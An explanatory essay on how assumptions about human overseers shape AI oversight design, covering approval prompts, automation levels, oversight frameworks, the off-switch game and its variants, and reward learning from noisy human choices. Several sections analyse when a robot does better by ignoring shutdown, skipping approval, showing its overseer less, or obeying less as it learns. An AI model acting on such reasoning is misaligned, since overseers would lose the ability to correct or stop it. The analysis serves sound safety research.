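# Human behaviour models in the design of oversight and control for automated systems

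## The overseer as a modelled part of the system

Human oversight of automated systems means giving a person, the overseer, the task of watching, approving, correcting or stopping what a machine does. Aviation, nuclear power and industrial production have relied on it for decades, and companies and public bodies now apply it to artificial intelligence. Whoever designs the arrangement has to decide what the machine displays, when it waits for an answer and which controls work. These decisions depend on what the designer assumes the overseer will do in each situation. That assumption is a human behaviour model, which some designers write as an equation and many leave unwritten.

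An AI agent that clears out a company's file storage might show an employee an approval prompt before it deletes a folder, with the folder's name, its size and two buttons, "Allow" and "Refuse". The designer added the prompt as a safeguard because nobody can undo a deletion. If the folder holds the only copy of last year's payroll records, the prompt protects them only if the employee reads the name, works out that the records matter, and presses "Refuse" even though a colleague is waiting for the disk space. The safeguard therefore depends on a prediction about the employee's behaviour, although the agent's code doesn't mention her.

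A designer who predicts how an overseer will behave assumes rationality (the overseer judges well), attention (the overseer notices what needs judging) and compliance (the overseer does what the procedure requires). Each assumption can fail on its own. For example, when a system asks to delete payroll records, an overseer who reads the request carefully may mistake them for junk files, and one who knows what they are may still allow the deletion because refusing means filling in a form.

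Behaviour models also differ in how much error they allow for. An idealised model leaves out known human limits, so the employee refuses every harmful deletion and allows every harmless one, however many prompts she has already answered. A noisily rational model lets her make mistakes, but she still picks the better option more often than the worse one, and her errors become rarer as the stakes rise. These errors partly cancel out when several people's judgements are combined. If three employees judge a deletion independently and each is right nine times in ten, their majority vote is right about 97 times in a hundred. Voting does not correct systematic errors, because they lean the same way. If everyone in the office thinks a folder with "old" in its name is worthless, adding more voters only repeats the mistake. These differences also matter in theoretical work such as the off-switch game,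 where a machine's reason to defer to a person depends on how well that person chooses.

### Approving and monitoring

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as one or more people supervising a system, usually with the power to change how it runs or its outcomes. This covers two different jobs, which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguished in a talk summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a research seminar report. A person may approve a system's output ("human in the loop") or monitor its decisions with the option to intervene ("human on the loop").

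In practice, approval and monitoring differ in what happens when the overseer does nothing. If an employee has to approve the deletion of a folder and goes to lunch, the agent waits and the folder stays. If her job is to watch a list of deletions and stop a bad one, the folder is gone by the time she returns. Monitoring therefore depends more on the overseer's attention, though approval can also fail because an absent-minded click counts as consent.

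Supervisory control is an older engineering term for an arrangement between a computer and a person. The computer runs a process by itself for short periods and under restricted conditions, while the person plans the work, gives instructions, monitors, and steps in or reprograms the computer when necessary. *Supervisory Control Systems* (National Research Council, 1983) described the resulting jobs as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

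### From display to stopping

The assumptions combine in a chain. An overseer stops a bad action only if the machine displays it, the overseer notices it, the overseer judges it to be bad, and the overseer stops it in time. As a formula:

P(stopped) = P(displayed) × P(noticed, if displayed) × P(judged bad, if noticed) × P(stopped in time, if judged bad)

With invented probabilities of 0.95 for display, 0.9 for noticing, 0.9 for judging and 0.95 for stopping, the product is about 0.73. More than a quarter of bad actions therefore get through, even though each step succeeds at least 90% of the time. If noticing alone falls to 0.3, as it might late in a dull shift, the product drops to about 0.24. Perfect judgement would raise that only to 0.27, so training people to judge better would address the wrong step.

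This is an illustration, and real steps are not independent. The formula is correct as long as each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Errors arise when someone measures the steps in separate studies and multiplies the averages, or changes one step and assumes the others stay the same. Fatigue, for example, impairs both noticing and judging. Suppose an overseer is fresh half the time and does both perfectly, and is tired the other half and succeeds at each with probability 0.8. Each step then averages 0.9, and multiplying the averages gives 0.81. The true figure for the two steps together is slightly higher, at 0.82, but all the misses occur in the tired hours, when the figure is 0.64. The average hides this difference, which matters for planning shifts.

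The chain covers only bad actions, but an overseer also meets harmless ones. Stopping a bad action is a hit, and stopping a harmless one is a false alarm. Prevalence is the share of actions that are bad. If the agent proposes 10,000 deletions a year at a prevalence of 1 per cent, 100 of them are bad, and at 0.73 the employee stops 73 of those. If she also refuses 2 per cent of the 9,900 harmless deletions, she produces 198 false alarms, and about 27 per cent of her refusals are warranted. If the agent then improves until prevalence is 0.1 per cent and her skill stays the same, she has about 7 hits and 200 false alarms, and fewer than 4 per cent of her refusals are warranted. Refusing now looks to her like a waste of colleagues' time. Plain accuracy doesn't help a designer much either, because at 1 per cent prevalence an employee who allows every deletion is right 99 per cent of the time without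 stopping any of the bad ones.

### What early schemes expected of people

*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report by Fitts and nine other psychologists, considered how to divide work between people and machines in future air traffic control. It includes eleven statements, now known as Fitts's list, about what each does better. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines are faster and more powerful, and are better at routine work, storing information briefly, computation, and doing many things at once.

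A list like this compares capacities. One of the report's examples is that the human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. That is true, but an overseer's usefulness depends on whether he is looking when the match flares, which the list does not cover. Read literally, the list implies that a person who can do a task will do it whenever it falls to him.

The chapter that contains the list contradicts this view. It calls monitoring one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert, citing early experiments on what researchers now call the vigilance decrement. It adds that nobody can decide intelligently in an emergency without having followed the traffic for a short time beforehand. It proposes that machines monitor people instead, with equipment that would, for instance, make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.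 Railways had long done something similar, with men moving the traffic and mainly automatic devices preventing collisions.

In the foreword, the committee's chairman, Morris Viteles, noted that readers might dispute such a low view of human monitors and called for research to settle the matter. He also passed on a reviewer's warning against modelling people as machines, since "the output of the human is not always simply a function of input". This is also a fair objection to much of the later work.

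*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Designers mostly remember it for its ten levels of automation, which range from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer carries out the whole task without direction. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ in whether it tells the person afterwards.

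The payroll prompt sits at level 5. This is useful to a designer because it shows who formally holds the decision, but it doesn't show whether that person exercises it. Level 5 rests on the assumption that the person makes a judgement before approving, and level 6 on the assumption that somebody is watching during the time allowed for a veto. Moving up a level also changes the person's work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens returned to the ten levels in 2000. Their paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, makes the point that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and can impose new demands for coordination. An operator who used to choose the action and now approves one is doing a different task, and his record at the old task is weak evidence of how well he will do the new one.

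### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues approach the problem from the other end. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what must be true of a person who can reliably do that. Their answer is four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, which interventions exist and what would follow from them.
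- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A malfunctioning stop button gives only a "pseudo-option".
- Self-control: the person can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests.

Sterz and colleagues take the first three conditions to amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. All of this comes in degrees, and "effective" means effective enough for the context, but they leave open how much is enough. The conditions are therefore more useful for identifying clearly ineffective oversight than for confirming that an arrangement is good enough.

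The three assumptions match the conditions unevenly. Attention falls under self-control. If supervising a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails that condition. Compliance needs both self-control and fitting intentions, and incentives can undermine the intentions. For example, an overseer who must file a report explaining each override, and expects to have no good explanation, may let a bad output stand. Causal power corresponds to none of the assumptions, because it concerns the machine and the organisation. Even an excellent overseer cannot stop a system with a button that doesn't work, and a designer who worries only about human failings will overlook this.

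Rationality is hard to place because good judgement has no condition of its own. A judge who sees a high risk score before reading the file may know every relevant fact and still weigh the facts badly. Sterz and colleagues count this as damage to epistemic access, arguing that the score makes people selectively aware of evidence that agrees with it. This stretches the meaning of "sufficient knowledge" a long way. It seems clearer to treat knowledge and judgement separately, because a better display may fix gaps in what the overseer knows without improving how they weigh it.

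There is some evidence on how the conditions are related. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. Taking away a person's power may therefore also weaken their sense of knowing what is going on. However, these reports of feelings do not establish that the participants actually knew less. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control and intentions to job design: stimulating work and some autonomy should help people keep their attention on the task, and a satisfying role makes suitable intentions more likely, though no designer can rule out ill will.

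*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed framework of 2026, which turns the conditions into a process. The framework describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor the effects. It treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants intervening. Its three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervening closely match the chain from display to stopping.

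| Step in the chain | Precondition in Gaube and colleagues | Condition in Sterz and colleagues | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed | Information availability | Epistemic access | None; depends on the machine |
| Noticed | Information detection | Epistemic access, self-control | Attention |
| Judged bad | Information interpretation | Epistemic access | Rationality |
| Stopped in time | Oversight capability, intervention feasibility | Causal power, self-control, fitting intentions | Compliance |

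Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report. Systemic oversight covers many outputs over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. The third layer is the enforcement of regulations and contracts, including the legal duties of oversight. The layers matter for the behaviour model because some faults can't be seen in individual cases. A hiring system that treats one group slightly worse may never produce an output that an attentive, sensible overseer would stop.

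To test the framework, Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The hiring case revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. Finding such a gap on paper is useful, but it does not measure how many bad outputs anyone stops. The researchers also warn that the real-time layer has limits. They note that where many AI agents interact, a person may be unable to oversee them as they run, and the system may need guardrails in place before deployment.

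## The rational overseer in the off-switch game

The file-storage agent waits for an answer to its approval prompt because its designer programmed it to wait. A more capable machine that picks its own actions to reach a goal might have reason to skip the prompt, since a refusal would keep it from the goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when such a machine does better by leaving a person in control. In their game, the machine's own calculation includes the model of human behaviour.

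### Moves and payoffs

The game has two players, a robot and a human overseer. The robot has one possible action, such as deleting a folder, and it moves first. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. The overseer moves only if the robot waits, and she then either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action's value to her, U, may be positive or negative, and both players receive the same payoff.

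| Robot's move | Payoff if the overseer would stop it | Payoff if the overseer would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The overseer knows U but cannot write her preferences down in full, so the robot has to work with an estimate. Its "belief" is a probability distribution over U, and its "incentive" to wait is a difference between two expected values. If π(U) is the probability that the overseer allows an action worth U, the incentive is

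Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the value of waiting. The second is the value of the best the robot can do alone, which is to act if the action's expected value is positive and switch itself off otherwise. When Δ is positive, waiting is the best move.

A rational overseer allows every action with U above zero and stops every action with U below zero. If the robot waits for her decision, it gets all the possible gains and none of the losses, whereas acting without waiting exposes it to both and switching itself off yields neither. Waiting for a rational overseer is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes (Theorem 1).

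Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Waiting for a rational overseer is worth 0.8, because she lets the good action through and stops the bad one. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference, 0.4, which is the expected loss she prevents. It shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good, but it doesn't vanish. At a 99 per cent chance of a good outcome, waiting is still better by 0.02.

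The theorem is a version of a result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who uses it properly. The overseer's decision reveals whether U is positive or negative only because it depends on U. If the switch went off at random, the expected payoff from waiting would be some fraction of E[U], and the robot could always do at least as well by deciding alone.

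Corollary 1 covers a robot that is certain of U. If the robot knows that U is 1, acting yields 1, and waiting has an expected value equal to the probability that the overseer allows the action. Any chance of a mistaken refusal therefore makes waiting worse. With a perfectly rational overseer, the two are equal, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should build machines that are uncertain about their objectives.

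In the same paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. A designer who adds uncertainty to secure deference therefore risks making the robot less useful.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

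To allow for error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational overseer, whose probability of allowing the action is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The parameter β measures how noisy her choices are. Near zero she is rational, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin flip. With β = 1, she allows the action worth +1 about 73 per cent of the time and the one worth −2 about 12 per cent of the time, so waiting is worth about 0.54, more than the 0.4 from acting. With β = 2, she allows them about 62 and 27 per cent of the time, and waiting is worth about 0.39, slightly less than acting.

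Theorem 2 gives a general formula for the case in which the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

The variance measures how unsure the robot is. E[π′(U)] is the overseer's average responsiveness, meaning how much more likely she becomes to allow an action when its value rises slightly. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so a correction stops it. If μ is negative, a correction allows an action the robot would not have taken. The first term is what the robot gains because these corrections depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if they did not.

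The formula follows from a property of normal distributions, that E[U × π(U)] equals μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)]. Subtracting the value of the best move the robot could make on its own leaves the two terms. With a rational overseer, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the terms are about 0.24 and 0.16, and the incentive is about 0.08. Doubling the standard deviation raises the terms to about 0.70 and 0.31, and the incentive to about 0.40.

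The paper's example of a negative incentive is an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, so the variance is small. The toddler's decision to press the off switch depends very little on how well the car is driving, so responsiveness is close to zero. Obeying the switch would bring little benefit and could stop the car for no reason, so the car does better to keep going. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the argument concerns a limited capacity to reason and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

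An adult who could judge the driving perfectly but is looking at her phone is about as responsive as the toddler. Theorem 2 measures how her decisions vary with the value of the action, so a weak connection between the two affects the robot in the same way whether it comes from poor judgement or from not looking.

### Inattention and the incentive to wait

The noisily rational formula describes inattention poorly. In the formula, the probability that the overseer allows a harmful action is below one half for any value of β, and it falls as the harm grows. Someone who presses "Allow" out of habit may let nearly everything through, and won't take more care over a high-stakes request if they haven't read it.

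Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed this restriction. Their version accepts any belief about U and gives the overseer separate error rates for good and bad actions. The value of waiting becomes

P(good) × average gain × P(allowed, if good) − P(bad) × average loss × P(allowed, if bad)

Take an overseer who stops 10 per cent of good actions and allows 20 per cent of bad ones. In the earlier example, waiting for her is worth 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.64. If her attention lapses and she allows 90 per cent of bad actions, it is worth 0.36. Acting is worth 0.4 in every row of this table:

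| Overseer | Good actions stopped | Bad actions allowed | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Fallible but attentive | 10% | 20% | 0.64 |
| Inattentive | 10% | 90% | 0.36 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

The third row differs from the second only in the share of bad actions she misses, yet the robot now does better without her. Inattention alone can therefore remove the robot's incentive to defer. In this example, waiting is the better choice only if her hit rate is more than twice her false alarm rate, so an overseer with a 10 per cent false alarm rate has to catch more than 20 per cent of the bad actions. The section on compliance reports how many dangerous actions people miss in practice.

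In the last row, the overseer approves everything, so waiting is worth exactly as much as acting, and any penalty for asking makes acting the better choice. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes such a penalty and a separate one for overseeing. When the AI asks and the human trusts it, the payoff falls by exactly the penalty for asking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also lets the human choose between trusting the AI and overseeing it. The original game, which assumes the human's attention, is the special case in which she always oversees and can only permit or shut down.

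The incentive to ask also weakens when faults are rare. The payroll employee of the previous section stopped 73 per cent of bad deletions and refused 2 per cent of harmless ones. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, asking her is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad deletion is more than about 2.7 times the benefit of a harmless one. At 0.1 per cent, with the same skill, the figure is about 27 times. Losing the only copy of the payroll records easily exceeds both thresholds, but misplacing a draft may not.

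The robot calculates all these values from its model of the overseer, which may be wrong. A robot that assumes a rational overseer will defer to an inattentive one, who will approve 90 per cent of the bad actions. If the robot instead has an accurate record of her behaviour, it will stop asking for her approval. Better data about people can therefore make a machine less deferential, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on the machine's incentives alone.

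One response is to penalise the robot for bypassing the overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a penalty for disabling the switch as a possible addition to the model. In the inattentive row, acting beats waiting by only 0.04, so a penalty slightly above 0.04 would make the robot wait again, but the overseer would still stop only one bad action in ten.

### What the robot knows and the overseer doesn't

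The overseer in the original game knows exactly what the action is worth to her. Real overseers often lack this knowledge because the value depends on facts that only the machine has checked. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player private information and finds that a robot may do better by not deferring, even to a perfectly rational human.

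Their main example is a file deletion. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot has obtained some code for the job and knows whether it suits the old version ("legacy") or the new one ("modern"), again with equal probability. The payoffs from running the code are:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
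| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human can base her decision only on her version. On 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so she refuses to let the code run, and on 2.0 it is +2, so she allows it. The expected payoff over all four cases is 1. This rises to 7/4 if the robot runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. Legacy code can do little harm, and if the robot asked about it, a human on version 1.0 would refuse code that would have worked.

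Garber and colleagues also prove that the robot can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, the robot may defer less to a better-informed human. In a variant of the game with three operating-system versions, the robot always asks a human who sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, she can judge one of the two types of code accurately, and the best joint strategy has the robot ask only about that type, which raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3.

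Communication also has mixed effects. A robot that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer. When the channel is limited, adding one more possible message can change the robot from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

These results describe the best possible pair of strategies, which requires the human to consider why the robot is asking. Garber and colleagues therefore also study a human who ignores this and judges by her own information alone, which they consider closer to how people play such games in experiments. The surprising effects on deference remain, and with this human, giving her more information can also lower the payoff. A robot that serves her interests could then have a reason to show her less, which is a concern for interface designers because the robot may also control the display.

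### Repeated decisions and costly questions

The original game has one move, and the overseer's decision is the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if other sources were available, the robot might disable the switch, learn about U from them, and then decide. The game also assumes that asking the overseer carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues keep this assumption and credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results depend on it.

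In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a human who has trouble telling apart options of similar value. She first sends the robot a set of comparisons between options, which contain errors for this reason, and the robot estimates her preferences from them before deciding whether to defer. They regard this as more realistic than the model by Wängberg and colleagues, in which an irrational human tries to minimise her own utility. With only two options, the difference between making errors and minimising utility is mostly one of interpretation, since any mistake means choosing the worse option.

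The main results still hold. A robot always does best to defer to a rational human if it is uncertain about her preferences, and never does best to defer to an error-prone human if it is certain of them. Adding a penalty for communication breaks the tie in Corollary 1, so a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that someone who wants to keep the off switch should not penalise the robot for asking.

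*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a person in each of many rounds, and either follows it or does what it estimates she wants. The paper measures obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order, and the advantage of autonomy as the extra reward compared with following every order. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is rational. Otherwise it sometimes disobeys, which raises its expected reward.

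In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were in fact best for the person. We would expect this from Corollary 1, since each order reduces the uncertainty that made deferring worthwhile. When the person made more errors, autonomy eventually had a larger advantage, but the advantage took longer to appear because noisy orders carry less information. Deference based on uncertainty may therefore be temporary, and its loss is harmless only if what the robot has learned is correct.

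### When the robot's model is wrong

One of the two kinds of error Milli and colleagues tested is a wrong estimate of β, the parameter for how noisy the person's choices are. This error doesn't change the actions of a robot that uses the preferences under which the person's past orders are most probable, because changing β rescales the robot's estimate without changing which option ranks highest. The actions of the theoretically optimal robot, which averages over all the preferences it considers possible, can change. However, the result assumes that people are noisily rational, and Milli and colleagues state that they are not.

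Leaving out something the person cares about causes more trouble than including irrelevant features. If the robot's model doesn't include whether a folder is the only copy, an order to keep the folder looks like a mistake. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than robots that followed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more and still did better than robots that followed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards the more complex model.

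Another proposed check has the robot obey its first ten orders and test whether an estimate from each order alone would have led it to the same action. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass, so frequent failures mean that its features are incomplete and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check recovered much of the loss.

A robot's mistaken assumption about why people act can also leave them without influence over it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot stacking blocks, where only the person knows which of two shapes she wants. Her shape needs the next block at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone. When she places a block at the side, the robot gives that move a probability of 100 per cent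 under her shape and 50 per cent under the other. If it started with a probability of 20 per cent for her shape, her move raises this only to 33 per cent, and the robot goes on to build the wrong one. Placing a block on top would make the robot more confident in the wrong shape, so neither move helps her.

This failure occurs no matter how rational the robot assumes she is. The robot can avoid it by modelling her as someone who chooses her moves with its response in mind. It can then identify the shape she wants as soon as she places the block at the side, because a person who wanted the other shape would have used the top. The example contains no off switch, so it concerns correction through ordinary work, but an overseer could face the same problem if the machine misinterprets her signals.

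Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the appeal to information behind Theorem 1, because an AI agent might not value learning, and even one that does might not learn people's actual preferences. Across 1,000 runs simulated by Benavoli and colleagues, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred, while robots that kept a measure of uncertainty sometimes did. The researchers interpret every failure to defer as disabling the off switch, but a machine that skips a prompt may still be possible to stop.

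Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a programming error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half. Its code has a 0.1 probability of containing a sign error that makes it count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders. This causes the loss in 5 per cent of all cases and subtracts 2.5 from the expected value, more than the human can ever gain. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that ignoring it is better for the human. Theorem 1 doesn't apply, since it requires the robot's beliefs about her preferences to be correct, and this robot's beliefs stay wrong however much she tells it.

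If the designer hard-codes the robot to obey the shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. The fix still fails if the faulty robot can take a route on which the button doesn't work. Carey also tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a working robot shut down, and a reward equal to what the robot would otherwise expect works only if avoiding the button reduces its reward. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little correct code as possible, such as one small verified module, but these examples show that even a perfect module fails if the robot can bypass it.

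## Learning what people want from imperfect choices

The robot in the off-switch game starts with an estimate of what the overseer wants. In practice, designers usually have to infer this from people's choices, which are imperfect evidence. If an employee refuses to let an agent delete a folder, she may value the folder, or she may have misread its name or pressed the wrong button. To infer what she wants from her refusal, a system needs a human behaviour model, which gives the probability of each choice for each thing she might want. If the model is wrong, the system may pursue a goal that nobody has.

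### The Boltzmann model

Most of these systems assume that people are noisily rational, and researchers call this assumption the Boltzmann model. If options A and B are worth rA and rB to a person, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

Here a larger β means fewer errors, whereas in the off-switch formula it means more. If one of two options is better by 3, the person picks it 95 per cent of the time at β = 1.

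Developers of language models use this formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developers then adjust a reward model, a program that scores answers, until the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier work often leaves β out, which amounts to setting it to 1.

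If the model is correct, comparisons are very informative, because each difference in value corresponds to exactly one probability. Anyone who knew all the probabilities could calculate all the differences. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier proof that, with unlimited comparisons from raters who see everything, the fit recovers the true values up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

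Systematic errors break this guarantee. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a tax question, one polished but wrong and the other clumsy but right, and 70 of them prefer the polished one. The fitted model gives the wrong answer a reward advantage of ln(7/3), or about 0.85 when β is 1. Under the Boltzmann model, a majority for the worse answer can only happen by chance, which becomes less plausible as votes accumulate. With 100 raters, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the advantage runs from about 0.42 to 1.27. With 10,000 raters who split the same way, it runs from 0.80 to 0.89, so more data narrows the interval around an estimate with the wrong sign. Setting β to 2 would halve the advantage but leave it positive.

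### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

A designer might hope to learn the raters' mistakes from the same data as their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person's behaviour depends on a reward function, which states how much she values each outcome, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions. The planner includes all her skills and biases.
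2. An observer sees only the actions. Even one who knows what she would do in every situation has no direct view of the reward function or the planner.
3. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly these actions. One example is a planner that produces them whatever the person values.
4. Her actions therefore don't rule out any reward function.

An employee who allows every deletion an agent proposes may want all the folders gone and reliably pick the button that achieves this. She may instead have no preference and click "Allow" out of habit. She may even want to keep every folder but reliably pick the wrong button. All three explanations predict the same clicks, past and future.

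If the observer is a machine that will act on her behalf, every course of action it could take risks a large loss, because at least one reward function consistent with her behaviour would make that loss at least half of the worst possible.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the third one, even though it seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the bad explanations are simple. A program that lists her actions needs only a short addition to specify that she values nothing and acts this way regardless, or that she values exactly what she does. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also adds very little, so an observer cannot use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

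They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is longer than these. It has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, and people's judgements of what counts as irrational vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. This claim is a conjecture, and all measures of program length depend on the choice of programming language. The result about reversed signs holds in any language in which reversing a sign is easy, so it is harder to avoid.

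Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. A few modest assumptions like these may be enough for a machine to infer the rest. In the tax example, assuming that raters want correct answers would make the 70 votes evidence of error. Someone has to defend that assumption, because some readers might prefer a clear approximation and the votes can't show whether they do.

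Ghosal and colleagues get extra information by giving people a known goal during a calibration phase and measuring how well they pursue it. This assumes that people adopt the goal they are given and that they make similar mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

### Experiments with wrong models

Researchers then measured how much a wrong behaviour model worsens the results. Much of this work appears in four papers from 2021 and 2022, all co-written by Anca Dragan of UC Berkeley. Most of the people studied are simulated, because a researcher can know for certain what a simulated person wants.

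Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated biased people by altering the equation that a rational planner uses to value its actions. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some were too optimistic about chance events, and some gave losses a different weight from gains. In 20 small random environments, a program used up to 30 steps of behaviour to calculate the probability of each of 64 reward functions. When it had the correct model of the bias, it often learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Every bias they tested had this effect at some strength, except the different weighting of losses and gains.

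In a simulated driving task, a program learned more about a driver's preferences when she planned less far ahead. She had one of four possible sets of preferences. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged into the next lane in much the same way under all four, so the program learned almost nothing about which set she had. When she planned only three steps ahead, she overtook by leaving the road if she valued speed enough, so the program gained about half the information it needed to identify her preferences with certainty.

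When the program instead assumed that a biased person was noisily rational, its estimates could be worse than its starting guess. For example, a short-sighted person takes a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond her planning horizon. A program with the Boltzmann model infers that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the large one. Similarly, an overseer who allows a folder to be deleted because a colleague is waiting for disk space gives misleading evidence about the folder's value. Chan and colleagues also found that a program that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still did better than one with the Boltzmann model.

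In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues compared a default β of 1 with a value fitted to calibration data, and found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a rater accidentally picks an answer that is worse by 1. At β = 1, the model treats her choice as about 2.7 times as likely if the answer is better by 1 than if it is worse by 1. At β = 5, the ratio is about 148, so the system treats her mistake as near proof that the answer is better. Underestimating β makes the system slower to draw conclusions, but if the rater never errs, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise choosing a low value when in doubt. The systems they tested average over all the reward functions they consider possible, like the optimal robot that Milli and colleagues studied, so a wrong β changes what they do.

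Fitting β also helped with some simulated biases, including short-sightedness, but not with optimism. In a study with seven real users, the fitted value improved what the system learned from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made no difference for comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the system could choose which kind of question to ask, because it could avoid asking for demonstrations that people did badly. Seven users are too few to estimate how large these effects are in general.

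A fitted β is an average, so it can obscure the errors that matter most. Suppose one pair in ten contains a polished wrong answer, and raters choose correctly in 30 per cent of those pairs and 90 per cent of the rest. Overall, they are right 84 per cent of the time. If the better answer's reward is always higher by 1, the fitted β is about 1.7. That value suggests the raters are fairly reliable, but the system will still learn to prefer polished wrong answers.

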